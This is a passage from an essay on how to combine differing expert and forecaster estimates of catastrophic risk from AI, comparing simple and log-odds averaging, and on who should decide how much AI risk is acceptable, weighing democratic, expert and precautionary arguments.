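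A reader of Lewis's essay simulated a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight one after another, each blending her own impression with the average guess so far. The more they deferred to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the truth. If everyone after the first person gives the average a weight of 80 percent, the first person's impression still makes up about 43 percent of the average after 100 guesses. A field that began with a handful of thinkers is at risk of the same problem, though the risk may have fallen as people trained elsewhere joined.

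### Combining the estimates

Someone who gives the specialists and a broader panel equal weight still has to choose how to combine their numbers. One way is to average them. The median was 25 percent at the summit and 5 percent among the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which gives an average of 15 percent. This only illustrates the method, because the two medians are for different events and their average isn't an estimate of either.

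The other common method averages the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3, and 5 percent means 1 to 19. Averaging the logarithms is the same as multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, which gives odds of 0.132, or a probability of about 12 percent.

| Weight given to the 25 percent figure | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|
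| One quarter | 10% | 8% |
| One half | 15% | 12% |
| Three quarters | 20% | 17% |

For these two figures, the method of averaging matters less than the weights, but it matters a great deal when the estimates are far apart. In the 2023 follow-up, the worried group ended at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. Averaging those probabilities gives 10 percent, while averaging the log odds gives 1.7 percent.

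A simple average is right for someone who thinks one of the two groups has the correct probability but has no idea which. Averaging the log odds makes more sense if both groups are imprecisely estimating the same probability from the same evidence, and their errors are as likely to multiply the odds by a given factor as to divide them by it. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that simple averages are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and he estimates the risk from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent. In a later discussion, he called log odds a sound default for his problem but conceded that there was also a reasonable argument for simple averages. Because both methods can be defended, people can choose one to get a lower or higher number, so they should say which they used.

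Both methods can also fail when people know different things. Lewis borrows an example in which two coins land heads and two people each see a different coin. Each person reports a 50 percent chance that both are heads, so any average is also 50 percent. But once they hear each other's answers, they can be certain that both are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. If specialists know more about AI systems and forecasters know more about how societies respond to danger, they would learn more by exchanging reasons than by averaging their estimates.

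### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

An engineer may know better than anyone that an old bridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing this year, but that doesn't entitle her to decide whether the town should close it. Closing it might add an hour to the journey to the hospital, and the residents have to live with either choice. Sandman argues that technical experts deserve no special credibility on questions of values and policy, though they often claim it. The same goes for AI specialists. Even if everyone accepted their 25 percent estimate, people could still disagree about how much present benefit to give up to reduce the risk, and about who should give it up.

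The democratic argument is that people who may have to bear a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it. Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on the people a policy would restrict. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and that officials must be able to explain to the public the probabilities they act on. If a government bans the open release of powerful models, a small company that depends on them can fairly ask for a better reason than a forecaster's hunch.

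These two demands conflict. A company that builds a possibly catastrophic system puts everyone at risk without asking them, while a government that stops it restricts the company based on a disputed forecast. Liberal principles alone don't settle which of the two has to justify itself first. Giving the public more power wouldn't necessarily weaken the specialists' case for caution, since about three quarters of Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, though many of them may be worried about jobs.

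Defenders of rule by experts reply that most voters will never study AI and that elections are too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Elected governments already let central banks set interest rates and medical regulators approve drugs. But legislatures give those bodies their goals, and the public can see whether prices rise or patients die. An agency charged with preventing extinction would be much harder to hold to account, because if nothing happened, its supporters would say it had worked and its critics would say there had never been any danger.

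As a compromise, elected politicians could decide how much risk is tolerable, and experts could judge whether a particular system exceeds that limit. Aviation works roughly like this. Regulators require that failures which would destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, and engineers can support such claims with component tests and decades of accident reports. AI developers can't yet support claims about loss of control this way, so applying the limit would revive the dispute about unreliable probabilities. National politicians also have a mandate only from their own citizens, but an AI catastrophe would affect people in other countries too.

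Many people who distrust the specialists' estimates still favour precaution, because even a heavily discounted risk can be worth reducing. Suppose an official divides the summit's 25 percent by 25 and treats the resulting 1 percent as the chance that everyone dies. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected loss is 82 million lives, and a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save about 8 million lives in expectation.

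Critics answer that precautions can cause deaths too. About 60 million people die each year. If the measure were a one-year pause, and it delayed by a year medical advances that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 6 million more people would die. At a risk of 1 percent, the pause would still prevent more deaths than it caused. At 0.1 percent, it would cause about seven times as many deaths as it prevented. Counting future generations would strongly favour caution, but how much to count them is another question on which specialists have no special authority.

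*Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects to the whole approach. It questions how much individual liberty people should give up because of forecasts that deserve little confidence, and proposes dismissing such long-range forecasts in favour of harms that people can already observe. This rule would keep governments from being swayed by anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster, but it would also lead them to ignore the first warnings of any danger that doesn't appear on a small scale first. There are already some small-scale examples of danger from AI, so even people who accept the rule have evidence to debate.
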